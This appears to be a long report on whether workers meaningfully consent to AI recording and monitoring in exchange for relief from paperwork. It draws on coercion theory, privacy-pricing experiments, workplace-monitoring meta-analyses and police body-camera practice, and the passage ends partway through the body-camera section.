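# Convenience and consent to AI monitoring of teams at work and in research

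## The bargain and the tests of consent

Employers, hospitals, police forces and laboratories increasingly record what people say and do at work and use AI to turn the recordings into notes, summaries, scores and warnings. People often agree to be recorded because it saves them some paperwork. The question of how much such consent should count is older than the software, and philosophers and research ethicists have developed fairly precise ways to ask it.

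Social work in England is an ordinary example of the trade. A social worker visits a family, takes few notes to keep the conversation personal, and writes the visit up afterwards, often late. Dozens of English local authorities are now trying out tools that record such meetings, transcribe them and summarise them into a standard template (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*). In a pilot of one such tool, Magic Notes, the British children's charity Coram (2025) found that social workers finished case notes and assessments 50–60% faster, and that write-ups of supervision meetings fell from 40 minutes to under 10. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, interviewed 39 social workers across 17 local authorities, and almost all of them reported meaningful benefits (Government Technology, *AI transcription in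 social work saving time*). The institute also found that the authorities were evaluating the tools for efficiency and not for their effect on the people who receive care. That effect matters because AI-written notes could have serious consequences if nobody reviews them properly, as Parker (2026) warns in *Scribe and prejudice*.

So the social worker gains an evening. The family gains, at best, a more attentive visitor, and its words go into a recording.

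### Terms

Burden relief is the chore that a recording system takes away or shortens, in this case the write-up. Logging is the continuous or routine capture of speech, video, location, screens or keystrokes during work. Ambient recording is audio or video capture that runs in the background without anyone operating it moment by moment. AI oversight of a team is the use of AI to read a group's logs and summarise, check, score or flag what its members do. A manager who had software compare the transcripts of everyone in the office would be doing this, but a single social worker's transcript does not amount to it. If the staff had accepted recording only to get their notes written, the comparison would also be a secondary use, which is the use of a record for something other than the purpose for which people accepted it. A bystander is someone on the recording who is not the person gaining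 the convenience, in this case the family.

People who accept logging usually want parts of their lives left out. An exclusion zone is a place, time, topic, application or person that the parties agree not to record, or whose records they agree not to use. There are four ways to maintain one.

A switch lets a person turn the recording off. A social worker, for example, can stop the app when a mother starts to talk about her own health. This works only if someone remembers to press the button and feels free to do so. A rule exempts a fixed place or time. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) reports, for example, that Maine's 2026 law on employer surveillance limits surveillance in the employee's home. Nobody has to stay alert for a rule to work, but it doesn't protect private conversations outside the exempt place or time. A filter is software that detects and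 drops sensitive material, so it protects only what it detects. Under an access limit, the system records everything but only a few people may open the recordings, and whoever runs the system can later change who has access.

### Where the tests come from

Meaningful consent is agreement that is informed, specific, free of penalty for refusal, and open to withdrawal. Most of this definition comes from medicine. The Belmont Report, published in 1979 by a US national commission on research with human subjects, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*). Researchers must tell volunteers the procedure, its purposes, its risks and its expected benefits, and must let them ask questions and withdraw at any time. They must also check that volunteers have understood, because people can miss even a complete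 explanation if it is rushed.

The Belmont Report distinguishes two ways consent can fail to be voluntary. Coercion is an overt threat of harm, made intentionally to get compliance. Undue influence is the offer of an excessive or improper reward, or of an ordinary reward to somebody especially vulnerable. The report says unjustifiable pressure usually occurs when people in authority urge a course of action, particularly where sanctions are possible, and concedes that nobody can state precisely where persuasion ends and undue influence begins. Read strictly, this covers much of what managers ask of their staff. That is one reason regulators doubt employee consent, and *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes the ground for their doubt as "the imbalance of power".

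The requirement that consent be specific comes more from a newer source, the affirmative-consent model in feminist writing on sex, which does not treat the absence of a "no" as a "yes". Planned Parenthood, the US reproductive-health organisation, summarised the model in five conditions, with the acronym FRIES: freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Under the last condition, agreeing to one thing does not mean agreeing to another.

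Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, applied this model to the workplace. In a study run at Microsoft Research, they recruited 15 people from 10 organisations in the US, the UK, Canada and India, and held six sessions of about 90 minutes, one of which was a single interview because the other participants dropped out or rescheduled. The participants were mostly researchers, designers and people who work in software, and some had a background in labour organising. The team asked participants to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, a fictional app that collects data in the background from a work computer and a wearable sensor and gives each worker insights into their own wellbeing. Using it is voluntary, but managers encourage it. Participants saw a deliberately vague consent prompt and then three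 possible improvements: a more detailed consent screen, a "boundary-setting" conversation with a manager and a developer, and a government policy on employee health data.

Their objections fell into four layers. The most basic was the difference in power, since the employer owns the devices, pays the wages and, in the US, often provides the health insurance. The second layer followed from the first, as workers do not know their rights, cannot really negotiate and may feel they have no choice. Several participants described consent at work as "tacit" or "expected". One, a software engineer who had organised for a union, said that raising doubts in the boundary-setting conversation would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". The third layer was the technology's own risks, such as sensitive inferences from harmless-looking data, readings that misjudge neurodivergent people, and a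 camera that catches colleagues who never signed up. The last was technical. Consent screens tend to be all-or-nothing, and people who have agreed rarely find an easy way to withdraw. Some refusals also stop the product from working, since an app cannot report on sleep without sleep data.

None of the three improvements satisfied everyone. Participants liked the detailed screen's separate choices, but one still felt that it presumed consent. Participants proposed opt-in enrolment, no penalty for refusing, outside oversight and regular chances to reconsider. One wanted managers not to know who had enrolled, because that knowledge can change what counts as normal. The same participant pointed out that people who get too many consent requests end up accepting or rejecting all of them. The engineer observed that even if encryption and access limits kept management from reading the data, management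 might still see who had clicked on the app.

Chowdhary and colleagues studied how fifteen articulate professionals reacted to an invented product. Their study can show what the objections are, but it does not estimate how many workers share them. The sample probably understates the pressure on people with less to fall back on, which a consent form would not record. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, one worker described being unable to refuse an employer's demands after a colleague was slapped over phone use that a camera had revealed.

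The study is also limited for this report's purposes because Amellio doesn't relieve people of any chore. Its participants did, however, discuss trading data for benefits. Two doubted that consent needs enthusiasm at all, because people often hand over data they would rather keep in order to get a service. The researchers agreed that enthusiasm is hard to judge when a manager is doing the encouraging. That is a good reason to drop it from a test of consent for burden relief, where people can accept monitoring without liking it. Another participant wanted to be treated "like a shareholder", with a return in proportion to the data given up. Burden relief is that kind of return, so it is strange that most discussions of consent at work leave it out.

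The informed and specific tests are harder to pass when AI processes the record. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a "consent gap" in which a person can agree to the collection of data and to particular uses, but cannot meaningfully agree to the many outputs that a generative system might later produce from it. A worker who accepts a transcript has a fair idea of what it is, but a year later the same recording might be used to produce a ranking of who interrupts whom.

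### Benefit or pressure

Suppose the worker knows all this and still agrees to be recorded, to avoid writing reports. One side of the dispute sees no problem, because an adult has weighed some privacy against some tedium and is the best judge of both. *Payment in challenge studies* makes a parallel argument about trials in which researchers deliberately infect paid volunteers. It argues that payment leaves volunteers better off in one way, and that they can still decline the offer. On this view, worries about undue inducement mainly lead to volunteers being underpaid. Likewise, a ban on accepting recording in exchange for relief from reports would leave the worker still having to write them.

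The other side argues that the source of the tedium matters. An employer who offers to relieve staff of a reporting chore generally imposed that chore and can make it heavier, whereas a researcher who pays volunteers did not normally make them short of money.

Philosophers have argued about the structure of threats and offers since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, both have the same logical form, in which P will bring about some consequence if and only if Q does a certain thing. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave them worse off than they would be without the proposal, and an offer if it would not. "Your money or your life" is a threat because the worse outcome is death, and without the proposal the recipient would normally stay alive. A travel agent's proposal is an offer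 because the worse outcome is having no holiday, which was already the recipient's situation.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat therefore depends on the baseline it is compared with. Nozick recognized at least two: a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, and a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used the baseline the slave would prefer, and so called it a threat.

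Two hypothetical firms illustrate the workplace version. In both, employees write reports on top of a fixed load of other work. Firm A has always needed five hours of reports a week from each employee, and it offers logging that cuts them to one. Firm B has always needed one hour. It raises the requirement to five and a month later makes the same offer in the same words.

| Hours of reports a week | Firm A | Firm B |
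|---|---|---|
| Last year | 5 | 1 |
| On the day of the offer | 5 | 5 |
| After signing | 1 | 1 |
| After refusing | 5 | 5 |
| Signing, compared with last year | 4 fewer | no change |
| Refusing, compared with last year | no change | 4 more |

The two employees' signatures look alike because, on the day of the offer, both choose between one hour of reports a week with logging and five hours without it. Suppose each dislikes the logging about as much as two extra hours of reports. (Experiments on reactions to monitoring can measure that dislike.) Signing is then equivalent to three hours of reports and refusing means five, so both sensibly sign. But the employee at Firm A ends up two hours a week better off than last year, while the one at Firm B ends up two hours worse off, because Firm B had itself added the four hours it now offers to remove.

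The difference between the firms is clearer when employees refuse. Suppose avoiding the logging is worth six hours to each employee instead of two, so both turn it down. Firm A's employee works as before, but Firm B's employee now spends four more hours a week on reports than last year. That is a penalty for refusal, even if the form calls participation voluntary.

### Which accounts can tell the firms apart

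A purely statistical baseline separates the firms only if someone fixes the date, because Firm B's proposal is a threat when measured from last year but an offer when measured from last week. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's work, lists a third baseline of his, the phenomenological one, which is how the proposal feels to the person receiving it. On this baseline the distinction also fades with time, since somebody who joined Firm B after the rise has never known a one-hour week and will experience the logging as a favour.

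Wertheimer's own test for coercion has two prongs. A proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, typically by violating a right, and leaves them no reasonable choice except to give in. The first prong depends on why the time spent on reports went up. If Firm B added the four hours only to make logging attractive, it should not have demanded them. If a regulator insisted on fuller records, the new requirement may be legitimate. Firm A's requirement is also open to question, since five hours of reports that nobody has ever read are a poor moral baseline, however long the practice has existed. Firm B may well not meet the second prong, because four hours of typing is unpleasant but most people could bear it.

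Joel Feinberg focused on pressure. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. Feinberg called this a coercive offer, even though the millionaire caused neither the illness nor the poverty, because it leaves her "no choice" except to comply or suffer something unacceptable. This kind of account cannot distinguish Firm A from Firm B, because the pressure is four hours in both cases. Unlike a history of the reports, however, it can explain why a single parent whose five hours come out of sleep may find Firm A's entirely innocent offer nearly impossible to turn down.

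The closest fit is Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), which imagines two factory owners on an island, both offering terrible jobs to a man stranded on the beach. One owner kidnapped him and left him there, while the other merely found him. Zimmerman argued that both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper actively keeps him from the situation he would much prefer, his life on the mainland. For an offer to be coercive, the preferred situation must also be feasible, as it plainly is at Firm B, where the one-hour week existed until the firm abolished it.

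Zimmerman considers motive by comparing two prosecutors who each bring a serious charge and then offer to accept a guilty plea to a lesser one. The first believes in the serious charge and thinks of the bargain afterwards, while the second brings the charge to frighten the defendant into the bargain. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive. Many employers are probably more like the first, having let paperwork grow for years, for unrelated reasons, before anyone tried to sell them a recorder. A useful test is whether the employer would still require as much paperwork if no recording product existed.

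Firm B quite possibly does not coerce its staff in the sense that would void a contract. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that a threat can be bad enough to count as wrongful interference without being bad enough to invalidate the victim's consent. Under the tests of meaningful consent, however, a lesser penalty for refusing can still count against consent, and Firm B imposed a penalty. The signatures it collected are therefore poor evidence that its staff think logging is a fair exchange for relief, even if a court would uphold every one of them. A ban on retaliation might not help. Illinois forbids employers to retaliate against employees who refuse access requests, according to *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, but Firm B imposed its penalty on everybody in advance and then exempted those who accepted logging.

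Firm A can also drift into Firm B's position. Suppose it fills the four hours it freed with new cases. Those who signed are back at their old workload, now with logging. Anyone who withdraws has five hours of reports as well as the new cases, which is four hours more work than before the scheme began. Nobody planned this as a threat, and the right to withdraw still exists on paper, but it has become harder to use. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) cites the sociologist Michael Burawoy's view that coercion and consent are not mutually exclusive, and that workplaces organise consent through negotiation and routine. Raising the expected workload a little every quarter is one such routine.

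### "Workers can leave"

One could reply that Firm B has only made its jobs less attractive. Harry Frankfurt argued along these lines against Nozick that a shopkeeper who raises prices does not threaten customers who can buy elsewhere. If other firms ask for one hour of reports and no logging, Firm B's staff can join them, and those who stay have shown that the job is still worth it to them.

The reply has some force. *Coercive Wage Offers*, a short reference entry with the same title as Zimmerman's article, notes that where many employers compete, no single one can easily close off a worker's options. It also reports Lawrence Alexander's objection to Zimmerman that capitalists could always hand their capital to the workers, who would prefer that, so if withholding a better situation makes an offer coercive, practically every wage offer is coercive. By the same reasoning, every firm could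 eliminate its reports, so every offer of relief would count as a threat. Firm B remains a clear case only because its employees already had the better situation.

Arnet (2026), in *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor*, grants that some people will leave over monitoring but denies that this settles anything, since the same argument would permit almost any practice. Leaving is often difficult: the labour market may be slow, the area may have few employers, or the whole industry may monitor. Even when people can leave, the burden of switching may be too great. If searching, lost seniority and starting again are as burdensome to someone as 200 hours of work, Firm B's four extra hours a week take fifty weeks to add up to that. For most of a year, a person can be right to stay and still be right to resent it. Staying shows that they prefer the whole job to the alternatives, but it is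 little evidence of how they feel about the logging that came with it.

The objection that rivals monitor too is awkward because their monitoring does not make Firm B's own conduct any worse. In Zimmerman's terms, each rival resembles the island's second factory owner, who takes advantage of the workers' lack of an exit without having caused it. Nozick went further, holding that a worker left with only bad options still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights. Against this, *Coercive Wage Offers* cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that workers can be free individually but unfree as a group. For example, a town might have a thousand office workers, thirty vacancies at firms that do not log, and twenty people looking. Any one of the thousand could leave, but they could not all do so, and the vacancies that stay open do not show that the other 980 have agreed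 to be monitored.

The option to leave is evidence about consent, but it does not replace the four tests. Its weight depends on how much a person would lose by leaving and how many people could leave at once.

### Questions for each case

1. What chore did the recording lift, and how big was it before anyone offered to lift it?
2. Who set the chore, and would it be the same size if the recording system did not exist?
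3. Who agreed, and who else is on the record?
4. Did the people who agreed know what AI would do with the record, including later uses?
5. Could they accept one use and turn down another?
6. What happened to those who refused, and what would it cost to withdraw now?
7. Could someone who disliked the terms go elsewhere, and could their colleagues do the same?
8. Which places, times, topics or people were to stay out of the record, did a switch, a rule, a filter or an access limit protect them, and did it hold?

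## Experiments on what people accept in return for being monitored

In the example of Firm A and Firm B, each employee dislikes logging about as much as two extra hours of reports a week. If real people had a fixed price like that, an employer could find it out and pay it, and much of the argument about consent could be settled by calculation. Researchers have been looking for such prices since the early 2000s, mostly among shoppers and students, and the prices they find depend heavily on how they ask.

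### Two dollars for anonymity

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports an experiment run over three weekend days at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Research assistants offered women entering two clothing stores a gift card for filling in a short survey. The survey was a decoy. The researchers wanted to see whether each of the 349 women would end up with a $10 card whose purchases nobody would link to her name or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to it.

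Some women received the anonymous $10 card and could swap it for the identified $12 one. Others received the $12 card and could swap the other way. Both kinds lay in open bins within arm's reach, so swapping took no effort. A shopper should leave with the anonymous card whenever she values $10 with anonymity more than $12 without it. That comparison doesn't depend on which card she held first, so standard economic theory predicts the same share of anonymous cards in both groups.

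The share of women who chose anonymity differed widely depending on which card they started with. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it (37 of 71). Of those who started with the identified card, 9.7% gave up $2 for anonymity (6 of 62). Two more groups started with neither card and chose from a printed sheet. In these groups, 42.2% took the anonymous card when the sheet listed it first and 26.7% when it came second, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Inattention doesn't explain these differences, because 95.7% of a control group took the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one.

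Anonymity was worth more than $2 to about half of the shoppers who stood to lose it, but to only about a tenth of those who had to give up $2 to get it. Acquisti and colleagues point out that these figures cannot both be the true preference. They also criticize earlier studies for treating the least people will accept to give up privacy and the most they will pay to get it as the same quantity. The best-supported explanation for the gap is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

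Employers can present the same trade in two ways. One might start with an unrecorded office and offer automatic notes to staff who give up some privacy. Another might record everybody by default and let people get their privacy back by returning to typing. The recordings and the hours saved are the same in both offices, yet the mall results suggest that far fewer people would refuse recording in the second. They also suggest that people can adopt a new baseline very quickly, since the shoppers had held their cards for only moments, while the employee who joined Firm B after its reports had grown had worked there for a while.

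The exact ratio is unlikely to carry over to work. The stakes were tiny, the shoppers were all women, and the people who would see the purchases were strangers with no say over the shoppers' wages. A shopper with an identified card could also keep embarrassing purchases off the record by paying cash, an option that someone whose microphone runs all day doesn't have.

### Convenience, and other people's data

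A larger experiment comes closer to burden relief. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) ran it as part of the rollout of a digital wallet to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They shuffled the order in which students saw the featured wallets, so that some took slightly more effort to pick. This small difference in effort tangibly affected which wallet students adopted, and their choices often contrasted sharply with the privacy preferences they had stated.

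One could defend the students by saying that a person can care about privacy and still trade some of it away. This defense works fairly well when they traded it for a reward, but less well when the order of a list affected their choice, since a student with a settled preference between two wallets should be willing to look a little further down.

Students who learned more about the privacy trade-offs were no less inclined to act against their stated preferences, and reassuring but irrelevant information made people more willing to give up data. Athey and colleagues conclude that the standard safeguard of informing people and letting them choose is unlikely to be effective. An employer still owes the person signing a full explanation, but cannot cite it as proof of meaningful consent, because the person may still have signed against their own preferences.

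The experiment also measured whether students would protect their friends' privacy, and a small incentive sharply reduced the share who did. The students who took it were rewarded for giving up someone else's privacy. The social worker who records a family is in a similar position, though with better reasons than the students had.

### Human and AI monitors

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on how people react when AI rather than a person monitors and evaluates them. In the first, 107 American adults recalled one occasion when AI monitored them and one when a person did. They remembered feeling less autonomy under AI (2.81 versus 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger desire to resist by complaining, gaming the system or leaving. The effects were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation,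 and the two occasions probably differed in more than who or what was monitoring.

In the second experiment, 157 students met on Zoom in small groups to think up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was just a Zoom account that the researchers had created. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that it was not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park. When invited to comment on the study, 30.9% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of the human group. The AI group also produced fewer ideas, averaging 6.07 against 8.37.

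Schlund and Zitek acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The human assistant left the room, came back and spoke, while the AI feed stayed throughout and sent its message in writing. A silent monitor that never leaves may annoy people whether it is human or AI. The third experiment, with 117 participants, removed these differences by giving both monitors a blank feed that stayed for the whole task and a written message. Criticism fell to 11.7% for the AI (seven of 60 people) and to zero for the human (none of 57). The gap in ideas also shrank a little, with averages of 6.18 under the AI and 7.74 under the human.

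The effect held up, but 30.9% is a poor estimate of its size. Every group was also told it was doing badly, and none worked unmonitored. The experiments therefore show how people respond to criticism from a supposed AI, but not how much they mind an AI that quietly writes up their meetings.

Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people expect software to miss context. A person who thinks the monitor will misread an innocent pause has to avoid pausing. van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, also argue that the loss of context is a key and overlooked influence on how online crowdworkers respond to algorithmic surveillance. Schlund and Zitek's experiments only partly support their explanation, because in the third, lower autonomy statistically accounted for the extra criticism but not for the missing ideas.

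Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had found nearly the reverse in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*. Across five experiments, participants were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than by humans, because they worried less about somebody thinking badly of them. Changing the stated purpose, the relationship to the human tracker or the kind of behaviour tracked did not remove the preference.

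The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if people have two separate fears, of being judged and of being misread. When a step counter reports only to its wearer, nobody else can judge the count, and the wearer knows about the bike ride it missed. Once the count goes to an insurer, the mistake matters and the wearer may have no chance to explain it. Schlund and Zitek read the earlier work similarly, as a finding about settings where people get feedback for their own use. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Raveendhran and Fast still found a preference for technology when they varied the purpose. But it suggests asking whether a manager sees the output of any workplace recorder, which may matter more to staff than whether software produced it.

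### Monitoring presented as help

Schlund and Zitek's last experiment varied the purpose of the monitoring. They asked 814 American adults to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analyses a sample of their calls. Each participant read that either an algorithm or a human would analyse the calls, and that the company would use the analysis either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their development. Participants rated their autonomy and their intention to quit from 1 to 7.

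| Average rating | AI evaluates | Human evaluates | AI gives feedback | Human gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomy under the AI than under a human. Their intention to quit was also 0.28 points higher, although this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.072). When the purpose was feedback, neither rating differed significantly between AI and human. Presenting the AI's analysis as help lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points, about three times the difference between AI and human monitors under evaluation.

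This result is weak support for simply renaming a monitoring dashboard, for two reasons. First, even in the most favorable condition, the average intention to quit was above the midpoint of the scale and the sense of autonomy was below it, so the framing made an unattractive job only somewhat less unattractive. Second, participants had no reason to doubt the sentence they read, whereas real staff can see what happens to the recordings. Using coaching notes in a pay review is secondary use, and it will make the employer's next promise harder to believe.

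In this experiment too, the help was advice and did not reduce anyone's paperwork. People may respond differently to coaching, which gives them more to read and act on, than to burden relief, which takes a task away.

### What monitoring does over time

Experiments that ask people to imagine working in a call centre cannot show how months of monitoring affect them. Evidence on that comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, combined 70 independent samples and expressed each result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

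| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These are small effects. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff and stress follows a bell curve. A correlation of 0.11 then means that about 54% of the monitored employees are in the more stressed half of the workforce, compared with about 46% of the rest. The performance figure is perhaps more awkward for employers, since they usually justify monitoring as a way to improve performance and there is no sign that it does.

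The correlations also vary widely around these averages. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 between studies, which is larger than the average. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings. The same calculation for job satisfaction (an average of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14) suggests that monitoring is associated with higher satisfaction in about a quarter of settings. Workers who say that the system suits them are therefore not necessarily deceived or frightened.

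It is harder to say what distinguishes those settings. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that organisations which monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect more positive attitudes. Siegel and colleagues had hoped to test whether monitoring in the employee's own interest does less harm to satisfaction and stress, but too few studies had tried it. They could compare monitoring with and without feedback, and the results are less encouraging than the telephone-sales experiment. With feedback, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. Without it, the figures were −0.10 and −0.02. The feedback in these studies was not necessarily coaching, since a screen that shows a clerk falling behind target also counts as feedback.

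The correlation between monitoring and stress also varied by setting, from 0.00 in laboratories to 0.16 in real workplaces. Laboratory tasks last minutes and don't affect anyone's livelihood, so these experiments may well understate the strain. The field figure may overstate it, because most field studies compare people who already have different jobs, and employers may monitor stressful jobs more. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, long before software could summarise a conversation.

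### Surveys of acceptance

Brinson, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring*, asked 633 people about keyboard and camera monitoring in remote work. People with more privacy concerns tended to report more reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom, and those with more reactance tended to have a worse opinion of the monitoring and lower job satisfaction. People who trusted their employer more tended to have a better opinion of the monitoring, and this relationship was stronger than the one between reactance and opinion. Respondents appreciated working from home and understood monitoring to be a necessary part of it.

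Brinson and colleagues reasonably interpret this as employees weighing risks against benefits, but "necessary" is a strange word for something people have weighed up and chosen. The survey also measured everyone only once, so it cannot separate people who accept monitoring because they trust their employer from people who trust their employer because it has monitored them decently.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, compared a much wider range of uses, 100 in all. Each of 589 American adults rated 12 uses for acceptability from 1 to 7 and ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability. Respondents most often ticked "beneficial" for using AI to do tedious tasks, with 87% of those who rated that use doing so. This suggests that the public sees the appeal of AI that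 relieves people of burdens.

However, perceived benefit mattered less for uses by organisations than for personal uses. For personal uses, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of people who saw a benefit went with a rise of 0.27 points in acceptability, other things equal. For uses by organisations, the figure was about 0.1 and not statistically significant. Dishonesty, unnaturalness and risk mattered more for these uses, as did reduced accountability to a lesser degree. Benefit may have mattered less partly because the tick box asked about benefit "to someone", and when an organisation uses AI, that someone may be the organisation. If so, workers could easily agree that a monitoring system is useful but still reject it unless it is useful to them.

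Consultancies report more dramatic numbers, which deserve less weight. Raveendhran and Fast cite a survey by Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, in which the share of employees willing to let employers track personal data rose from 10% in 2015 to 30% in 2018. The share was 50% if the employer was open about the purpose, but that figure adds a condition, so it does not extend the trend. Brinson and colleagues cite a finding from the job-advice site ResumeBuilder.com that nearly 70% of companies had seen employees resign over monitoring. This seems to point the other way, but a company would count towards the 70% even if only one of its ten thousand employees had resigned.

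### Valuing the benefit, or giving up

A worker may accept monitoring because they have decided the benefit is worth it, or because they think the recording will happen anyway and they might as well have the notes written for them. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper called the second attitude resignation in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a report on Americans' dealings with marketers. They counted people as resigned if they wanted control over what marketers learn about them but had come to accept that they have little. At work, a resigned person's signature looks the same as a satisfied person's, but it is much weaker evidence of consent because the resigned person never believed that refusing would change anything.

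Some evidence suggests that people accept monitoring because they value what they get in return, not because they have given up resisting it. In Schlund and Zitek's telephone-sales experiment, ratings varied with the purpose of the monitoring, which should matter little to people who have given up entirely. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a given AI use tended to accept it more, even when an organisation had probably made the choice for them. These people also saw more benefit and less risk in it, which resignation alone would not explain. However, people who are stuck with a system have a motive to find good in it.

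Other results look more like resignation, including the "tacit" consent that workers described to Chowdhary and colleagues. Acquisti and colleagues warn of a vicious circle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, sell more of it for small sums, and so come to feel they have even less. But their own experiment shows that low refusal rates are weak evidence of resignation, because loss aversion can produce very similar behavior. Any woman holding the $12 card could have given up $2 to become anonymous, immediately and with certainty, so she had no reason to feel resigned, yet nine in ten kept the card.

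People's views of monitoring are hard to measure partly because the monitoring nearly always comes with the benefit. Acquisti and colleagues describe the same problem with pharmacy loyalty cards, where a customer's view of the tracking can't be separated from their view of the discount. Schlund and Zitek varied the monitor and the purpose, and Raveendhran and Fast added the relationship and the type of behaviour, but neither pair varied relief from a chore separately from the recording. An experiment that did so would need four groups of employees. For the first group, AI would draft the weekly report from a few typed points, which gives relief without recording. For the second, it would draft the report from recorded meetings. The third group would be recorded but still write its own reports, and the fourth would write its own reports without being recorded.

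Suppose satisfaction averages 4 out of 7 with neither relief nor recording, 5 with relief alone and 3 with recording alone. If the group with both also averages 4, the relief has made up for the recording, but people still dislike being recorded just as much. If that group averages 4.8, the relief has probably changed how they feel about being recorded. An employer would see willing users in both cases, but in the first case those users would stop using the recorder as soon as someone offered the same relief without it.

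Detecting resignation takes a further step, because resignation is the belief that refusing won't prevent monitoring. An experimenter could offer some employees one hour of relief a week and others four, and credibly guarantee half of each group that nobody will record them if they refuse. If people value the benefit, acceptance might rise from 40% at one hour to 80% at four, with or without the guarantee. If they are resigned, 80% might accept even a single hour without the guarantee, because they expect to be recorded anyway, but far fewer would accept with it.

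## Police body cameras

A patrol officer who refuses to wear a body camera is usually disobeying an order, whereas an office worker can turn down a note-taking app and go back to typing. Officers do have some control over when the camera records, and researchers have counted how often they start it. Body cameras are therefore a poor example of individual consent, but they are useful for studying how people control recording when they are busy, frightened or in the wrong.

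### How the camera works

A body camera spends most of a shift on standby. In Chicago, officers put it into "buffering mode" before they leave the station, according to *Report on Non-Compliance with Body-Worn Camera Regulations* (2021) by COPA, the civilian office that investigates complaints against the city's police. In this mode the camera films continuously but doesn't save the video permanently. When the officer activates it, the camera starts recording picture and sound and also saves the previous two minutes of picture without sound. In 2019, Chicago lengthened this pre-event buffer from 30 seconds to two minutes. After activating the camera, the officer must keep recording until the incident is over.

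Until recently, footage stayed on the camera until the officer docked it. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) describes newer cameras that can stream it live to supervisors. Chicago requires lieutenants to review the video of any recorded arrest and a random selection of other recordings.

### What officers gain, and who asks them

The oldest benefit of body cameras to officers is evidence. Henry, Rojek and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras*, surveyed US police departments and sheriffs' offices. Agencies with cameras strongly agreed that the cameras protect officers from unwarranted complaints, much as a dashboard camera can clear a truck driver after a crash. COPA cites figures from New York's complaint board for May 2017 to June 2019 that partly support this.

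| Finding on the allegation | With body-camera video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | 31% | 13% |
| Officer exonerated | 30% | 20% |
| Unfounded | 14% | 11% |

In New York, "exonerated" means that the officer did what the complainant described but was within the rules, while "unfounded" means that it did not happen. Video therefore seems to clear officers mainly by showing that their conduct was lawful, and only occasionally by exposing a false complaint. It also goes with more than twice as many substantiated allegations. An officer who expects to behave well can reasonably see the camera as protection, but the same footage preserves mistakes, tone of voice and talk with colleagues for a supervisor to find. (The comparison is rough, since the incidents that officers film may differ from those they don't.)

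Few police departments let individual officers decide whether to accept being recorded. Chicago's order requires officers to record during law-enforcement activity, and a 2021 Illinois law gave every agency in the state until January 2025 to equip its officers with cameras. In Henry and colleagues' survey, 640 of 699 agencies had cameras. However, only 28% of the agencies contacted replied, and those with cameras may have been more likely to reply. Of the 59 agencies without cameras, 46 cited the price and only three cited a lack of support from officers or the community.

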